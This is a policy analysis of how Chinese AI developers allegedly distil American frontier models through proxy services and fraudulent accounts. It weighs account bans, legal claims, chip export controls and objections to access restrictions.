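Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to collect exchanges with those models for training.

The choice of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. People in China can use Chinese models directly, so any reseller there would have good reason to focus on American ones. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but MiniMax could have wanted to hide a profitable business that broke its suppliers' terms. Anthropic has not explained publicly how it connected the shell company to MiniMax, or published any evidence that MiniMax trained on the exchanges.

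Access restrictions may help this market grow. A programmer in Shanghai who can't buy Claude from Anthropic may buy it from a proxy service, which can then sell the programmer's transcripts to a developer. If Anthropic served China directly, fewer people would need these services. But developers could also more easily open accounts and collect answers themselves, so lifting the restrictions would probably not reduce distillation.

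### What the restrictions still achieve

Banning fraudulent accounts adds to the cost of each answer. Suppose an account costs $10 to set up. If the provider bans it after 1,000 requests, the setup cost adds one cent to each answer. If the provider bans it after 50, it adds 20 cents. At $20 per million tokens, a 5,000-token answer costs 10 cents, so the faster ban would nearly triple the total price, from 11 cents to 30.

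An extra 20 cents per exchange might make a university group give up. For the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, it would come to about $30 million, which a company of Alibaba's size can pay if the answers are valuable enough. Delay may matter more to Alibaba than money, because a developer that loses its accounts halfway through a campaign has to rebuild them, and Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

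The access rules also give providers a simpler reason to ban an account. A provider only needs to establish where the user is or who owns the company, whereas banning someone for distillation requires working out what the model's answers are for. Anthropic used its region policy against the two toxin researchers, whose work its biological classifier had mostly let through.

Restrictions on particular developers also become less effective when their models spread to other companies. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that other Chinese developers adopt extracted capabilities through open-weight models and published techniques. If one company distils Claude and publishes the resulting model, its competitors can distil that model without using Anthropic's services.

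A provider would therefore have to stop nearly every company that tries to distill its models. Anthropic described campaigns by seven companies in September. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of stopping each one, it would stop all seven about 21% of the time. Stopping only some of them would still have some value, because a company that succeeded might keep its best model private, and each round of distillation loses some capability.

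### Legal claims over a model's answers

A provider that can't keep a distiller out might try to sue. In *Learning or Extraction?*, Tiwari (2026) concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal" in the United States and that no existing law is sufficient alone.

Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Text that a model generates on its own therefore has no copyright for a distiller to infringe.

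Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A model's weights may qualify, but a provider sells the model's answers to anyone who pays. Tiwari finds a possible basis for a claim in *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had hired a hacker to copy 43 million quotes from an insurance software company's public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that it might be improper to take more quotes with a bot than a person feasibly could.

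A distiller similarly collects answers that are harmless individually. But Compulife had given the public only implied permission to look up quotes, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to send automated requests. Tiwari considers it an open question whether extraction within such permission could be improper. Hidden reasoning may qualify for protection more readily than ordinary answers, since providers encrypt it and try to stop customers from reading it.

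Contract is the most direct basis for a legal claim, because the major providers forbid customers to use model outputs to train competing models. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If SenseTime bought transcripts from a vendor, the vendor or its supplier, rather than SenseTime, may have broken Anthropic's terms. MiniMax's alleged shell company would have accepted the terms itself, but Anthropic might have to persuade a court to hold MiniMax responsible for the shell company's breach.

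The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits unauthorized access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Act merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. It is therefore a poor fit for a customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers, but a much better fit for someone who uses stolen API keys and never had permission.

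The legal case is weakest against a distiller who pays, uses a real name and stays within the usage limits. Anthropic alleges the use of false identities and stolen credentials, which would be unlawful even if the model's answers were never used for training. It would still be difficult to prove who was responsible and to enforce a judgment in China.

The same uncertainty affects sanctions. IAPS suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions over serious trade secret theft, but the government would first have to decide that harvested answers involve a trade secret. The new distillation act would avoid this requirement by defining "model extraction attacks" as a separate category.

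The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the act but argues that the act's definition is too broad and relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Because companies write those terms and can change them, a provider could in effect help decide what conduct leads to sanctions. The paper recommends that Congress instead write a narrow rule about the method and scale of extraction. Such a rule could cover fraudulent accounts and large-scale collection without threatening a student who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand answers.

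### Whether chip controls limit distillation

Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and that American chip export controls therefore limit both distillation and ordinary training. Uren calls chip controls the government's most effective tool and criticizes the White House memo for leaving them out. He suggests that the administration may have wanted to avoid a quarrel before Trump's planned meeting with Xi.

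The argument is weak for the first stages of distillation. The provider's chips generate the answers, so the distiller needs almost no chips of its own to harvest them, and fine-tuning needs few. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model with one pass over 6.4 billion tokens, the estimated size of R1's fine-tuning set, would take roughly 0.04% as much computing power. Even 400 billion tokens, the upper end of Nathan Lambert's estimate for the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, would take less than 3%.

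Chip controls matter more before and after those stages, when the developer pre-trains its base model and later trains the student with reinforcement learning. Uren cites DeepSeek's V4 as evidence that chip shortages hurt developers. DeepSeek tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's, which delayed the release significantly.

Scarce chips make distillation more attractive, and FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the distillation act, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. Chip controls and access rules may therefore work better together. The controls restrict what a company can do with harvested answers, and the rules make it harder to use those answers in place of chips. IAPS wants the government to treat the two issues together.

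American chip policy has not been consistent enough to test this. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

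Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, much as a foreign subsidiary could once buy access to Claude. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November addresses such rentals. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the rule aims to limit China's ability to train its best models on American chips. If the rule works, it should limit reinforcement learning more than it limits harvesting.

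### Objections and replies

The ownership rule excludes many companies that have nothing to do with distillation. As worded, it would cover the Swedish carmaker Volvo Cars, because Geely, a company based in Hangzhou, China, owns most of it. The rule would therefore block even uses that pose no obvious danger, such as a Volvo engineer getting help with a spreadsheet.

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies can hardly resist their legal duties to the state, regardless of where they operate or what their employees would prefer. This is a fair reason for caution about subsidiaries that handle sensitive work, but a less persuasive one for excluding every subsidiary from every model. For advanced biology, Anthropic recommends trusted-user programs, in which the company would vet institutions and monitor their use. A similar arrangement for foreign subsidiaries would cost more to run but exclude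 fewer harmless customers.

Another objection is that restrictions push China to build its own technology. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, says the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman, makes the same argument about chips. He voted in 1998 to put satellites under strict export rules, and foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, noting that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

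The Huawei figures fit his argument, but demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere, and China already wanted its own chip industry before the controls began. Supporters of the controls can also argue that a delay is useful even if China eventually catches up. Losing access to frontier models could help Chinese developers in the long run. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Kratsios also sees this dependence as a weakness, calling distilled capabilities "fragile foundations". If he is right, cutting off access would hurt the companies most at first, then give them a strong reason to develop capabilities of their own.

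Critics also suspect that American companies are presenting a commercial interest as a security problem. Cheaper models trained on Claude's or GPT's answers take customers from the originals. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, citing Bloomberg, says the companies worry about lost customers and lower prices as well as less safe copies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says open-weight copies threaten the business model of companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars. Writers at Fudan University describe the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls.

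The ownership rule is some evidence that Anthropic's motive wasn't purely commercial. TRT World reports that the rule could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's terms already restricted customers from training competing models, so the company didn't need to turn away carmakers and banks to protect itself from competitors. But the rule may have earned it goodwill in Washington, where it was lobbying for tighter chip controls that would hold back its Chinese rivals.
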